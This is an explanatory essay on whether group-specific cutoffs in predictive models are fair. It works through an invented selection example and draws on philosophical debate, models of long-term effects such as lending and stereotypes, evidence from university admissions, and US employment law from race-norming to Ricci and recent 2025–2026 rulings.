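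Weinfeld's point about history seems right, but it doesn't settle the matter, because the same history is the main reason for the adjustment. Each applicant can reasonably expect an organisation to consider the information it has about them. That favours using school quality or family circumstances where the files contain them, and using group membership only for what the files leave out. It also counts against reserving places that some applicants cannot compete for at all. One letter came from Martin Staniland, a scholar of Africa whom a state university refused even to interview for a post because he was not Black. Dworkin defended racial preferences in general but conceded that this refusal may have been unreasonable.

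### The cost to people who did no wrong

Simon, Sher and Goldman all objected that preferential hiring puts the burden on young white men looking for their first jobs, the people least likely to have discriminated against anyone. Staniland added that the people who ran such programmes had secure posts and bore none of it. Many algorithmic adjustments distribute the burden in the same way. A new cutoff applies to new applicants, while people the organisation selected under the old rule keep their places.

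The philosopher Mary Anne Warren replied that men who lose out because of a preference for women have probably gained from sexism at other times, or will later. This is plausible on average, but it does not show that any particular man has gained as much as he loses. Rachels, more cautiously, accepted that preferences might be unjust to some white applicants, but thought that having none would be unjust to Black applicants who had started at a disadvantage.

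Another reply is that refusal is not a punishment, so being innocent is not a ground for objecting to it. Under the unadjusted rule, the organisation also refuses people who did nothing wrong, including 36 of B's middle scorers who would have succeeded. This answers the charge that the organisation is blaming the 48 for history, but it does not explain why 48 people should bear a burden that belongs to society as a whole. The lottery gives A's high scorers an equal risk of refusal, but those who lose the draw bear the whole burden. Their complaint is therefore strongest where a place is rare and valuable, and weak where they can easily find a similar one.

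### An explicit cutoff or a selector's judgement

Some people accept a modest preference when people apply it but dislike writing it into software. A selection panel can read an applicant's whole file and treat group membership as one consideration among many, whereas a group-specific threshold applies the same adjustment to everyone in the group, rich or poor.

The University of Michigan's undergraduate admissions office once automatically gave 20 points to applicants from under-represented minorities, while its law school reviewed each file as a whole. But the law school's director of admissions frequently checked reports on the racial make-up of the incoming class, and African Americans made up 6 to 7% of each class. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the undergraduate system produced similar results, and the two systems differed only superficially.

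Leaving a preference unstated does not lessen any wrong it does to the people it displaces. Dworkin described a law school that quietly weights minority applicants' test results differently to reach the numbers it wants, and called this "devious" compared with a school that admits what it is doing. This criticism applies to race-blind models that use proxies to get the same effect. Such models can also displace the wrong people, as happened to the short-haired women in the simulated hiring data.

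An explicit cutoff has practical advantages for the people it passes over. They can learn how large the preference is and what is lost because of it, here 48 places and 7.2 successes, and argue that it should be smaller. Two applicants with the same file and group face the same rule, whereas one panel member might give a large preference and another none. An auditor can check whether the cutoff still matches its justification. All this requires the organisation to disclose the rule.

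A person using discretion can notice an exception that nobody planned for, which a model may miss. Developers can reduce this difference by giving the model more information about applicants' circumstances. A single model can also repeat a mistake more widely than a panel can. If many employers buy the same scoring tool and use the same cutoffs, they may all reject the same applicant.

### Making people worse off for nobody's benefit

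In the invented example, each person from A who loses a place makes room for someone from B. Some fairness methods instead harm the better-off group without helping anyone, which is called levelling down. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) describes a hypothetical system that predicts who will develop lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white ones. The hospital first changes its least certain "low risk" predictions for Black patients to "high risk". This finds more cancers but also leads to some unnecessary scans. The hospital continues until further changes would cause too many false alarms. Black patients are now better off, but a gap remains.

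The hospital could close the gap in cancer detection by changing some white patients' predictions from high risk to low risk. The system would then find the same share of cancers in each group and satisfy equal opportunity, but it would miss more cancers among white patients without making any Black patient healthier.

Ordinary fairness methods tend to lower the advantaged group's results as well as raise the disadvantaged group's, because they look for the most accurate model that satisfies the fairness constraint. Changing a borderline prediction reduces accuracy only slightly, so the most accurate way to close a gap is to change borderline cases in both groups. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran example code from two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360, and reported that the disadvantaged group's figures rose while the advantaged group's fell. Developers can easily overlook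 the fall because they usually report only the size of the gap.

The invented organisation could also level down. If it refused 240 of A's high scorers and left their places empty, it would select 160 people from A and 40 from B. Both groups would have a selection rate of 20%, which satisfies demographic parity, but the organisation would lose 180 expected successes and nobody in B would gain a place.

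Mittelstadt and colleagues object that levelling down harms people needlessly and wastes a chance to reduce real inequality. They add that it fails by the standards of most theories of justice, since few egalitarians care only about equality. It can also insult the group it is meant to help. When a court ordered Jackson, Mississippi, to desegregate its public swimming pools, the city closed them all. This treated Black and white residents equally, but everyone understood that the city had done it to avoid integration.

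They do allow exceptions. In Oregon, Benton County stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone until the state decided whether same-sex couples could marry, and many gay and lesbian residents saw this as support. Colleges that spend lavishly on men's sports may have to cut some of that spending because they cannot afford to match it for women. There, the men's loss pays for the women's gain, so the case is closer to redistribution than to the cancer example.

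The same distinction explains why the 48 cannot complain of levelling down. Places are limited, and each one they lose goes to someone in B. Similarly, if a hospital uses predictions to allocate a fixed number of scans, a scan that a white patient loses may go to a Black patient who needs it more. The levelling-down objection is decisive only when the better-off group's loss frees nothing that anyone else can use.

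As an alternative, Mittelstadt and colleagues propose "levelling up", in which developers set a minimum rate that every group must reach and do not reward a model for lowering any group's rate. On census data used to predict high incomes, they raised women's rate of favourable predictions to match men's without changing men's. This reduced accuracy more than ordinary demographic parity did. A smaller increase, to the rate women would have had under ordinary parity, reduced it less.

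For the invented organisation, levelling up would mean selecting half of each group. It would select all 400 of A's high scorers and 100 people from B (the 40 high scorers and all 60 middle scorers). This displaces nobody and adds 36 expected successes, but it needs 500 places instead of 440. The minimum rate therefore answers the objections of the 48 only if someone will fund the extra places. It also assumes that a favourable decision benefits the person who receives it, which is doubtful for a borrower who then defaults.

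### What people think of such algorithms

Lima and colleagues asked ordinary Americans about preferences of this kind in two experiments, one about choosing whom to interview for jobs (598 people) and one about release on bail (595). The participants, recruited online, all read about an algorithm that had learned from past human decisions. A control group read nothing more. Each of the others also read that the algorithm either favoured groups that had suffered discrimination, favoured groups that had been privileged, or treated all groups equally. Participants then rated the algorithm's fairness from 0 to 6, along with its objectivity, their trust in it and their support for it.

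| The algorithm favouring disadvantaged groups, compared with one that... | Difference in fairness rating, hiring | Difference in fairness rating, bail |
|---|---|---|
| treated all groups equally | −1.22 | −1.99 |
| came with no description of how it treated groups | −0.55 | −0.85 |
| favoured privileged groups | +0.90 | +0.25 (not statistically significant) |

On average, people saw the preference as less fair than equal treatment in both settings. In hiring they still thought it clearly fairer than a preference for the privileged, but in bail they saw little difference between the two. That fits the idea that equal treatment matters more when someone's liberty is at stake than when a job interview is, though the researchers suggest other reasons, such as that applicants compete for jobs and defendants do not compete for bail. These averages hide the political split over hiring and the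 racial split over bail. Men and women did not differ significantly in how they judged the preference.

The descriptions named no groups, so participants had to supply their own. When asked who had been marginalised, 82% mentioned racial minorities, 23% women or men and 16% people on low incomes. Two people who gave the same rating may therefore have had different policies in mind.

Ratings like these can show which premises people dispute and how much resistance an adjustment is likely to meet. That resistance matters to anyone who defends the adjustment by its effects, since resentment could undo some of the good. But the ratings cannot show whether the 48 have a justified complaint, because a majority can be wrong about what it owes a minority or what it is owed.

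The study also tested an easier case than that of the 48. Its algorithm favoured disadvantaged groups among people "with similar qualifications", which is close to a tiebreaker. Participants never judged a rule that passes over someone with a 75% chance of success in favour of someone with a 60% chance. They also read that the algorithm "was found to be" favouring a group, which makes the preference sound like a newly discovered fault. They might have rated the preference differently if an organisation had chosen it openly and explained it as a correction for faulty records.

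## Does it help the group it favours in the long run?

The adjustment may also harm members of group B. They may receive loans they can't repay, a lower standard may give them less reason to acquire skills, or colleagues may doubt the ability of everyone in the group. Most research on these harms uses mathematical models, and small changes in the assumptions can reverse the results. The best evidence on preferences used in practice comes from American university admissions.

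### Loans that hurt the borrower

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018, *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*) modelled how different lending rules change a group's average credit score over one round of lending. In the model, borrowers' scores rise if they repay and fall if they default, and the scores of people refused a loan stay the same.

"Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning" assumes that repaying a loan adds 75 points to a borrower's credit score and defaulting subtracts 150. A loan then raises the borrower's expected score only if the chance of repayment *p* is above two in three, since 75*p* must exceed 150(1 − *p*). Banks are usually stricter. If a default costs the bank four times what a repaid loan earns, it breaks even at 80%. A bank that maximises profit therefore never lowers a group's average score, but it turns away people with chances between 67% and 80%. Lending to them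 would raise the group's average score, while lending to people with chances below 67% would lower it.

Liu and colleagues applied this to 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. When a default cost the bank four times what a repaid loan earned, demographic parity required so many loans to Black applicants who were unlikely to repay that the average score of Black applicants fell. Equal opportunity had about the same effect on Black borrowers as profit maximisation. When a default cost ten times what a repaid loan earned, the bank lent more cautiously to everyone, and demographic parity no longer lowered the Black average.

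In the invented example, if the places were loans with these effects, each high scorer from B would gain 18.75 points on average and each middle scorer would lose 15. The high scorers would gain 750 points in total, and the 40 extra loans to middle scorers under equal opportunity would reduce the group's gain by 600. If the records missed one in five of B's successes, evenly across scores, the middle scorers would repay 75% of the time and the same 40 loans would add 750 points. Liu and colleagues proved this more generally. A bank that underestimates a group's scores lends it too little, so a fairness rule does harm under fewer conditions.

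Equal opportunity can also fail by making the bank lend less to the disadvantaged group. This happens when, under the unadjusted rule, the bank already lends to a larger share of the people who would repay in that group than in the other, which can occur when the disadvantaged group is very unequal internally.

Liu and colleagues suggest choosing the cutoff that raises the disadvantaged group's average score the most while keeping lost profit within a limit. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) proposes a similar idea for training, a method that looks for the most accurate model that keeps a measure of later effects within set limits. Both approaches need a good estimate of how a decision affects people. The 75-point gain for repaying and the 150-point loss for defaulting were assumptions. If a default lowered a score by only 75 points, a loan would raise the expected score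 of anyone with a better than even chance of repaying.

### How a quota can confirm a stereotype

In lending, the harm comes from people's existing chances of success. A preference might also change those chances by affecting whether people train. The standard analysis is Coate and Loury's *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?* (1993). In its model, employers decide which workers get a better job that only trained workers can do well. Employers see each worker's group and a test result, but not whether the worker has trained. Workers train if the cost is less than the expected benefit, and the distribution of costs is the same in both groups.

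The following numbers fit their main example. Trained workers pass the test 70% of the time and get an unclear result 30% of the time. Untrained workers get an unclear result 20% of the time and otherwise fail. The better job is worth 0.7 to a worker, on a scale where the cost of training is spread evenly from 0 to 1. A trained worker in that job earns the employer two-thirds of what an untrained one loses it. If a share *π* of a group has trained, promoting its members with unclear results pays when

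0.3*π* × 2/3 ≥ 0.2(1 − *π*),

which means when at least half the group has trained.

Two situations can then persist. If employers believe that most of a group has trained, they promote people with unclear results. Training raises a worker's chance of promotion from 20% to 100%, which is worth 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, so 56% train and the belief is correct. If employers believe that fewer than half have trained, they promote only people who pass. Training then raises the chance from 0 to 70%, which is worth 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so 49% train and that belief is correct too. Two identical groups can therefore end up in different situations, and no single employer can change this, because workers train before they know who will employ them.

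Suppose group A is in the better situation, group B is in the worse one, and the government requires employers to promote the same share of each. If B is only 5% of the workforce, A has so many unclear cases that refusing them would be expensive. It is cheaper for employers to promote B's unclear cases and some of the people in B who failed the test.

| Group | Chance of the job if trained | Chance if untrained | Share who train | Share who get the job |
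|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 20% | 56% | 65% |
| B before the quota | 70% | 0% | 49% | 34% |
| B under the quota | 100% | 37% | 44% | 65% |

The quota nearly doubles B's share of good jobs, but it makes training less worthwhile, because an untrained worker from B now has a 37% chance of promotion. As fewer people train, employers have to promote more workers who failed the test, which weakens the incentive further until the share who train settles at 44%. This makes the stereotype that B is less qualified more accurate. If the government then lifts the quota, employers go back to promoting only people who pass, and B loses its gains.

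The quota has this effect only under certain conditions. Coate and Loury proved that it must remove the stereotype if a stricter standard always lowers the share of a group that gets the job. As a rough guide, they say this holds when the test reveals little about training, or when training is a poor investment for the average worker even under the best incentives. The effect also depends on group size. With these numbers, if B were more than about 9% of the workforce, employers would rather refuse some of A's unclear cases than promote people who failed, and the argument would no longer hold.

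Preferences can widen a gap in skills even if the groups differ at the start. If training is harder for members of B, perhaps because their schools were worse, a modest preference can get more of them into good jobs while reducing the share who train.

Coate and Loury generally think it is better to pay disadvantaged workers who get the better job than to pay or force employers to promote them. In the example, making the job worth 3% more to B would raise B's training rate to just above half. Employers would begin to promote B's unclear cases, training would rise further, and the government could then withdraw the payment. This fails if employers promote nobody from B, because a reward can't motivate people who see no chance of earning it. In that case, they think progress is possible only with a quota.

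*Some Experimental Evidence on the Coate and Loury Model of Affirmative Action* (Carlin, Kidd and Pot, 2007) reports a laboratory test of the theory. The experiment easily reproduced the good outcome but not the patronising one, because participants invested more than the theory predicts. The paper attributes this to a certainty effect, the extra value people place on a guaranteed outcome. Under the quota in the example, training guarantees the job, so real workers may be less easily discouraged than those in the model.

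### Equal opportunity instead of a quota

In Coate and Loury's model, the government can count promotions but can't see what an employer believes about each worker. Zhu (2023), in *The Impact of Equal Opportunity on Statistical Discrimination*, points out that a regulator can audit those beliefs when a machine-learning model produces them. The regulator can then require equal opportunity, which here means that trained workers from each group have the same chance of getting the better job.

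In the example, all of A's trained workers get the job, so equal opportunity requires that all of B's do too. Employers have to promote B's unclear cases, but they gain nothing by promoting anyone who failed the test, because no trained worker fails. At first they promote 59% of B and 65% of A. Equal opportunity doesn't make them close that gap by promoting people who failed, as a quota would, and training is now worth the same to members of both groups. B's training rate rises to 56% and its promotion rate to 65%, and the regulator can lift the rule without undoing either. Zhu proved that every stable outcome under equal opportunity treats the groups alike.

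The proof assumes that the groups start out identical, that the useful parts of the evidence mean the same thing in both, and that the employer's model is nearly accurate. If training costs members of B more, fewer of them will train even when the incentives are equal. The proof also shows only that the groups end up equal, and both could settle at the lower training rate.

Zhu also shows that no rule can reliably achieve this when the data omit group membership. A labour market that discriminates can produce the same anonymous data as one that doesn't, so a regulator who sees only those data can't tell them apart. This counts against race-blind use, at least where the aim is to change incentives.

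### Can a temporary preference have lasting effects?

Hu and Chen's *A Short-term Intervention for Long-term Fairness in the Labor Market* (2017) models a labour market with entry-level jobs, where employers must hire the same share of each group, and permanent jobs, where they may hire whoever has performed best. A group's reputation is the share of its members who have recently done well at work, and a better reputation makes training easier for the next generation. Hiring more people from the disadvantaged group at entry level therefore improves its reputation and training, and each reinforces the other. Eventually employers hire equally from both groups without the rule.

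The rule doesn't cover permanent jobs, so workers from B still have to perform well to get one. This preserves the incentive that Coate and Loury's quota weakened. The result also depends on the groups having equal ability and on the link between reputation and the cost of training. Without that link, the gains would not pass to the next generation.

Mouzannar, Ohannessian and Srebro (2018), in *From Fair Decision Making To Social Equality*, use a more general model, in which an institution that can tell exactly who is qualified selects people over many rounds. The share of each group it selects affects how many are qualified in the next round. The institution can reach demographic parity by refusing qualified people from the advantaged group or by accepting unqualified people from the disadvantaged group. With the invented organisation's split of 80% to 20%, and no limit on places, it would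 accept unqualified people as long as a failure cost it less than four times what a success earned.

Under Mouzannar and colleagues' assumptions, refusing qualified people leads to equality, but it can leave the population less qualified than if the institution had done nothing. Accepting unqualified people may not lead to equality, but if it does, the population ends up at least as qualified as before. The outcome depends on how the people accepted respond, which the paper leaves open. The gap can close if they learn what they lack once accepted, but it can persist if they conclude that they needn't prepare.

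### Stigma

Opponents of affirmative action often argue that a lower standard makes others doubt everyone in the group. In the invented example, that doubt could be rational. Under equal opportunity, 54 of the 80 people selected from B are expected to succeed, or 67.5%, against 75% of those selected from A. A colleague who knew only someone's group would expect less of a person from B, including B's 40 high scorers, who would have been selected anyway. If the records missed one in five of B's successes, 84% of B's selected members would actually succeed, a higher rate than A's, but colleagues might go on doubting them.

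Krishnamurthy and Edlin, in *Affirmative Action and Stereotypes in Higher Education Admissions*, show that stereotypes caused by social inequality can persist even when a university ignores group membership and applies a single cutoff. If more of the advantaged group's applicants score far above the cutoff, its admitted students will be stronger on average even though everyone met the same standard. Removing this difference in averages would mean holding disadvantaged students to a higher standard, which few critics of preferences want. Stigma is therefore a harm to weigh against the benefits of admission, and it can't be the only test of an admissions rule.

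### What happened in university admissions

The mismatch hypothesis holds that admissions preferences harm the students they favour by placing them among better-prepared classmates. The law professor Richard Sander argued in 2004 that this mismatch caused Black students at American law schools to get lower grades and fail the bar exam more often, and that preferences therefore reduced the number of Black lawyers. Daniel Ho compared similar Black students at more and less selective schools and found that selectivity had no detectable effect on whether they passed the bar.

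California provided a larger test when Proposition 209 barred its public universities from considering race in admissions, starting with students who entered in 1998. Zachary Bleemer (2022), in *Affirmative Action, Mismatch, and Economic Mobility after California's Proposition 209*, linked records of everyone who applied to the University of California between 1994 and 2002 to their later degrees and wages. After the ban, Black and Hispanic applicants went to less selective universities and fewer of them earned degrees, with the largest declines among those with weaker academic records. They also earned about 5% less per year between the ages of 24 and 34, a loss concentrated among Hispanic applicants. These results are the opposite of what we would expect if preferences had been harming them. The ban also deterred thousands of qualified students from applying, which suggests that preferences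 can encourage people to compete as well as discourage them.

The Supreme Court's 2023 ruling against race-conscious admissions applied nationwide. By the colleges' own figures, the Black share of new students fell from about 13% to 5% at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2024 and from 11% to 3% at Amherst College, while at Yale it stayed at 14%. Harvard's fell from 18% in 2023 to 14% in 2024 and 11.5% in 2025. These figures cover only a few selective colleges and don't show whether the students who went elsewhere are worse off. The first class admitted under the ruling will not graduate until 2028.

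### What carries over to decisions by models

Bleemer's results are most relevant to decisions about opportunities that improve people's prospects, such as university places and traineeships. They are of little use for loans, because a borrower who defaults is left with a debt and no new skill. The calculation by Liu and colleagues is a better guide for loans. A lender whose model estimates each applicant's chance of repaying can easily apply this calculation by not lowering B's cutoff past the point where borrowers lose on average.

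The economist Peter Arcidiacono and colleagues argued in 2011 that a university can harm students who choose sensibly by admitting them only if it knows something about their prospects that they don't. Lenders with predictive models often know more than applicants about their chances of repaying. Telling applicants their estimated chance of repaying and what a default would cost them would let them turn down a loan that is likely to hurt them.

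Coate and Loury's problem arises only when people can affect the outcome and know the standard in advance. A hospital that lowers its cutoff for extra care gives nobody a reason to neglect their health. Applicants can't train less in response to a lower cutoff they don't know about, so disclosing a preference, which lets displaced applicants challenge it, may also weaken the incentive to train. The problem matters most in hiring and admissions with published criteria, where Zhu's result favours equal opportunity over demographic parity.

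An adjustment can also show whether it was justified, because an organisation learns how B's middle scorers would do only by selecting some of them. Of the 40 it selects under equal opportunity, about 24 should succeed if the records are accurate, and about 30 if the records missed one in five successes. Chance could hide that difference in a single round, but a few rounds should be enough to show which is true.

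## When does US employment law count an adjustment as discrimination?

Suppose the invented organisation is an American employer that sets different hiring cutoffs for groups A and B. An applicant rejected because of those cutoffs could sue under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bars employers with 15 or more staff from discriminating by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. No court has yet decided how Title VII applies to a predictive model that its developers changed to favour a group. The closest precedent involves an aptitude test from the 1980s.

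### Converting scores within each group

State employment offices in the US refer job seekers to employers. The US Employment Service, the federal agency that supports these offices, had a test called the General Aptitude Test Battery. By 1980 the agency's research suggested that the test helped predict performance in almost every job. But the median Black applicant scored higher than only about 16% of white applicants. An employer who selected applicants by raw score would have hired few Black applicants and risked a disparate impact claim.

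The agency therefore converted each raw score into a percentile within one of three groups (Black, Hispanic and everyone else) and referred applicants in order of percentile. Gottfredson reports in *The Science and Politics of Race-Norming* (1994) that for many skilled jobs a raw score of 300 became a percentile score of 79 for a Black applicant, 62 for a Hispanic applicant and 38 for anyone else. Applicants never knew about the conversion, and few employers understood it. The method achieves demographic parity, referring the same share of each group, if the applicants resemble the people whose scores the agency used to build its conversion tables.

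The Justice Department threatened to sue. The Labor Department had reached the opposite view of the law, according to the National Academies' *Issues in Equity and Law*. In 1986 the two departments agreed that the Employment Service would stop expanding the programme until a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, had reviewed it.

In 1989 the National Academies committee defended score adjustments because of the test's errors. The correlation between test scores and supervisors' ratings was only about 0.3, where 1 would be perfect prediction. Such a test turns away many people who would do the job well, and most of them are low scorers, so a group with lower average scores has more of its able members turned away. The committee did not claim that the test underrated Black workers. *Recommendations for Referral and Score Reporting*, a chapter of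 its report, says that a given score predicted roughly the same job performance in each group and, if anything, slightly overstated the performance of Black workers.

The committee illustrated this with 136 carpenters who were already in the job.

| | White, passed test | White, failed test | Black, passed test | Black, failed test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good workers | 60 | 11 | 8 | 8 |
| Poor workers | 9 | 11 | 5 | 24 |

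The test would have screened out 15% of the good white carpenters and 50% of the good Black ones, so it fails the criterion now called equal opportunity. According to *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018), the psychometrician Nancy Cole proposed this criterion in 1973, and the committee cited her work.

In the simplest case, the committee's correction adds (1 − *r*²)*m* to each minority applicant's score, where *m* is the gap between the groups' average scores and *r* is the correlation between scores and performance. The correction ranges from zero for a perfect test to the whole gap for a useless one. At *r* = 0.3 it is 91% of the gap, close to the full gap that the Employment Service's conversion added. Because the two methods are nearly the same for a test this weak, an argument for equal opportunity could support a method designed to produce demographic parity.

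The committee thought that the conversion and its own correction would each make scores only slightly less accurate, lowering their correlation with performance from 0.22 to 0.20. In one of its scenarios, where employers see the top 20% of majority applicants, ranking by raw score would refer only 4% of minority applicants, compared with 20% under the conversion and 19% under the committee's correction. The committee warned that the loss of accuracy would matter more to an employer with ten or twenty good candidates for every vacancy.

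Gottfredson objects that the test's mistakes fall on low scorers of every race, whereas the adjustment raises the scores of all Black and Hispanic applicants and nobody else. The carpenter data also show a drawback of the adjustment. If it raised Black scores until good Black carpenters passed about as often as good white ones, 14 of the 16 good Black carpenters would pass, but so would 17 of the 29 poor ones. More than half of the Black carpenters who passed would then be poor workers, compared with 13% of the white ones. Equal opportunity usually has some drawback of this kind when base rates differ, as they do here, where 78% of the white carpenters and 36% of the Black ones were good workers. But those figures come from supervisors' ratings, which the committee thought might be biased, and from only 45 Black carpenters.

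The committee recommended that the offices refer everyone who would qualify under either raw or converted scores. In its example, an employer who asked for four candidates would get six. Nobody would lose a referral, but the white candidates would face more competition, and the employer would have to decide how much weight to give race.

Congress instead banned score adjustments in 1991. By Gottfredson's account, the committee's idea of fairness entered the legislative history of a 1990 civil rights bill, which the president vetoed. The sponsors of the 1991 bill were trying to show that it did not require quotas, and they accepted the ban, which passed with almost no opposition. Section 703(l) of Title VII, as printed in the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*, now forbids employers, when choosing among applicants, to change the scores on employment-related tests, set different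 cutoffs or "otherwise alter the results" because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

The ban has no exception for adjustments that make a test more accurate. Bent imagines a city whose promotion exam has a written part, which predicts success only for white firefighters, and a field test, which predicts success only for the other firefighters. Weighting the two parts differently for each group would improve the predictions but would be illegal. If the invented organisation's score counts as a test, the ban also covers a lower cutoff for B, even though that cutoff would hold both groups to the same real standard when the records miss one in five of B's successes.

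Courts have applied the section strictly to race. Bent cites a 2006 appeals court ruling that Shreveport, Louisiana, used different cutoffs when it separated its civil service exam scores by race and sex. In 2001 another appeals court said that adding ten points to each Black candidate's score would violate the section. Courts have been more flexible about sex in fitness tests. They have let an employer require 30 push-ups of men and 14 of women because the two standards were equally demanding.

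### Discarding a test after seeing the results

An employer that cannot adjust a test's scores might decide not to use the test. New Haven, Connecticut, did this, which led to the Supreme Court's decision in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the leading case on how far an employer may go to avoid a disparate impact.

In 2003, 118 of the city's firefighters took exams for promotion to lieutenant or captain. The city had paid a consultant $100,000 to develop the exams. The consultant interviewed officers, rode along with them on duty, and included extra minority firefighters in this research so that the exams would not unintentionally favour white candidates.

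| Exam | White candidates who passed | Black candidates who passed | Hispanic candidates who passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lieutenant | 25 of 43 (58%) | 6 of 19 (32%) | 3 of 15 (20%) |
| Captain | 16 of 25 (64%) | 3 of 8 (37.5%) | 3 of 8 (37.5%) |

The city had to fill each vacancy from the top three scorers. All ten candidates in line for the eight lieutenant posts were white, as were seven of the nine in line for the seven captain posts. Some firefighters threatened to sue if the city used the results, and others if it didn't. The city threw the results out, and a group of white and Hispanic firefighters who would probably have been promoted sued.

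The lower courts held that wanting to avoid a disparate impact is not an intent to discriminate. The Supreme Court disagreed by five votes to four. It held that the city had rejected the results because the higher scorers were white, which was disparate treatment, however good the city's aim, unless the city had a legal justification. To justify such a decision, an employer must have a "strong basis in evidence" for believing that it would be liable for disparate impact if it did not act. The majority rejected the firefighters' argument that avoiding a disparate impact could never justify such a decision, and the city's argument that it was enough for an employer to honestly believe the decision was necessary.

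New Haven did not have that evidence. The pass rates for minority candidates were well below four-fifths of the white rate, but a gap like this only means that the test needs justifying. The city would have been liable only if the exams were unrelated to the job, or if it had refused an equally valid alternative with a smaller disparity. The city pointed out that weighting the written part at 30% instead of 60% would have let it consider three Black candidates for the open posts. The majority saw no evidence that this weighting was equally valid, and added that adopting it might have broken section 703(l). Rounding the scores into bands after seeing them, to make minority scores look higher, would have broken that section.

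The invented organisation's single cutoff selects 20% of B and 50% of A, a gap similar to New Haven's. By the same reasoning, that gap alone would not justify favouring B. Outside evidence that the records missed many of B's successes would help much more, because it would cast doubt on whether the score measures job performance. But the Supreme Court did not say that a strong basis in evidence would also excuse different cutoffs, and section 703(l) has no such exception.

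Timing was important to the decision. Many of the firefighters had studied for months, and the city changed the rules only after it knew the results. The Supreme Court said that Title VII does not stop an employer from considering, before it gives a test, how to design it so that everyone has a fair opportunity regardless of race.

An earlier case, *Hayden v. County of Nassau* (1999), went further. The county had developed a police entrance exam with the Justice Department after earlier exams had a disparate impact. Applicants took 25 sections, but the county counted only nine, partly because that combination narrowed the racial gap while still predicting performance. Applicants who did worse as a result sued and lost in the federal appeals court for New York. The court reasoned that the county had scored everyone in the same way, and that wanting to reduce the harm to minority applicants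 did not amount to wanting to harm the others. Section 703(l) did not apply, because the county had not altered anyone's score on the basis of race.

*Ricci* did not overrule *Hayden*, but the two are hard to reconcile. Nassau County chose its nine sections after the applicants had taken the exam, much as New Haven might have changed its weighting. An employer that relies on *Hayden* today would be safer choosing its exam sections before anyone applies.

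### Openly preferring a group

Title VII has also allowed some open preferences since *United Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979). As Kim describes the case, Black workers had been almost completely shut out of skilled jobs at a Kaiser Aluminum plant, holding 1.83% of them in an area whose workforce was 39% Black. Kaiser and the union set up a training programme that chose workers by seniority but reserved half the places for Black workers until the two percentages roughly matched. Brian Weber, a white worker with more seniority than some of the Black trainees, sued and lost.

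The Court allowed the plan because it shared Title VII's purpose of breaking down old patterns of segregation, did not require the company to dismiss white workers or stop them from advancing, and was temporary. In *Johnson v. Transportation Agency* (1987), the Court applied the same test to a public agency that had promoted a qualified woman, Diane Joyce, ahead of Paul Johnson. The agency had counted her sex in her favour when filling the post, which was in an area of work where women were significantly under-represented. Johnson lost the case.

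These decisions are the best legal support for openly favouring group B, but they are hard to apply to predictive scores. Kaiser chose among workers by seniority, not by a test, and both cases came before the 1991 ban. Bent reads that ban as applying even to an employer with a valid affirmative action plan. So an employer might lawfully reserve some training places for an under-represented group, yet break the law by lowering that group's cutoff on an aptitude test to get the same result.

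Using group membership to break a tie between equally qualified candidates is also a preference, because it decides who gets the job. In *Taxman v. Board of Education of Piscataway* (1996), a New Jersey school board had to lay off one of two equally senior and qualified teachers, and it kept the Black teacher to promote diversity. The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New Jersey, held that this violated Title VII because the board was not remedying discrimination or its effects.

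Displaced applicants can now bring such claims more easily. Some courts used to require members of a majority group to show "background circumstances", meaning evidence that their employer was unusual in discriminating against the majority. The Supreme Court unanimously struck down this rule under Title VII on 5 June 2025 in *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services*, as the employment law firm Littler explains. The 40 people from A whom the invented organisation displaces under equal opportunity would therefore have to prove no more than someone from B who claimed discrimination.

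In *Massey v. Borough of Bergenfield* (2026), the Third Circuit sent to trial most of a discrimination case that the lower court had dismissed. Christopher Massey, the white deputy chief of a New Jersey police department, was passed over for chief in favour of Mustafa Rabboh, an Arab Muslim captain. The council members who chose Rabboh admitted considering race and religion, and one testified to preferring him partly because "he's a minority". They also gave other reasons, including his interview and long-term plan.

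In Massey's case, the Third Circuit said that a bare preference for diversity is not a legitimate, non-discriminatory reason for an employment decision. The town's equal opportunity policy did not help its defence, because a valid affirmative action plan has to identify an imbalance and give the basis for that finding, set a goal for correcting it, and set standards for reaching the goal. The ruling is a limited guide to Title VII because Massey sued under New Jersey law and the Constitution, although the court treated the state law's wording as equivalent to Title VII's. The court also left the jury to decide whether the town had discriminated. Still, an employer that justifies a lower cutoff only by saying it wants a more diverse intake would be giving displaced applicants useful evidence.

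The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, has also withdrawn its support for voluntary affirmative action plans. On 30 June 2026, three weeks after the Justice Department criticised the EEOC's reading of disparate impact in an opinion, the EEOC rescinded its affirmative action guidelines and the corresponding section of its compliance manual. According to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026), these documents allowed plans that remedied past or present discrimination or corrected imbalances in traditionally segregated jobs, as long as the plans were temporary, flexible and narrowly tailored. The EEOC said the guidelines conflicted with Title VII and existing case law.

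The withdrawal leaves *Weber* and *Johnson* in place, because an agency can't overturn Supreme Court decisions, but it does remove some protection for employers. Title VII protects an employer that relies in good faith on the EEOC's written interpretations. Employers that followed the guidelines while they were in force may therefore still have a defence, but new plans will have to rely on the two court decisions alone.

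### Two views of race-aware models

Bent and Kim both think that employers can lawfully consider race to make a model fairer, but they start from different assumptions. Bent assumes that a displaced applicant could make out a case of disparate treatment and asks how the employer could answer it. The employer could show the strong basis in evidence that *Ricci* requires, rely on the room that *Ricci* leaves for voluntary efforts to comply with the law, or defend the adjustment as part of an affirmative action plan under *Weber* and *Johnson*. Bent concludes that much algorithmic affirmative action should survive legal challenge, including under section 703(l), where courts would have to decide whether a machine-learning model is an "employment related test".

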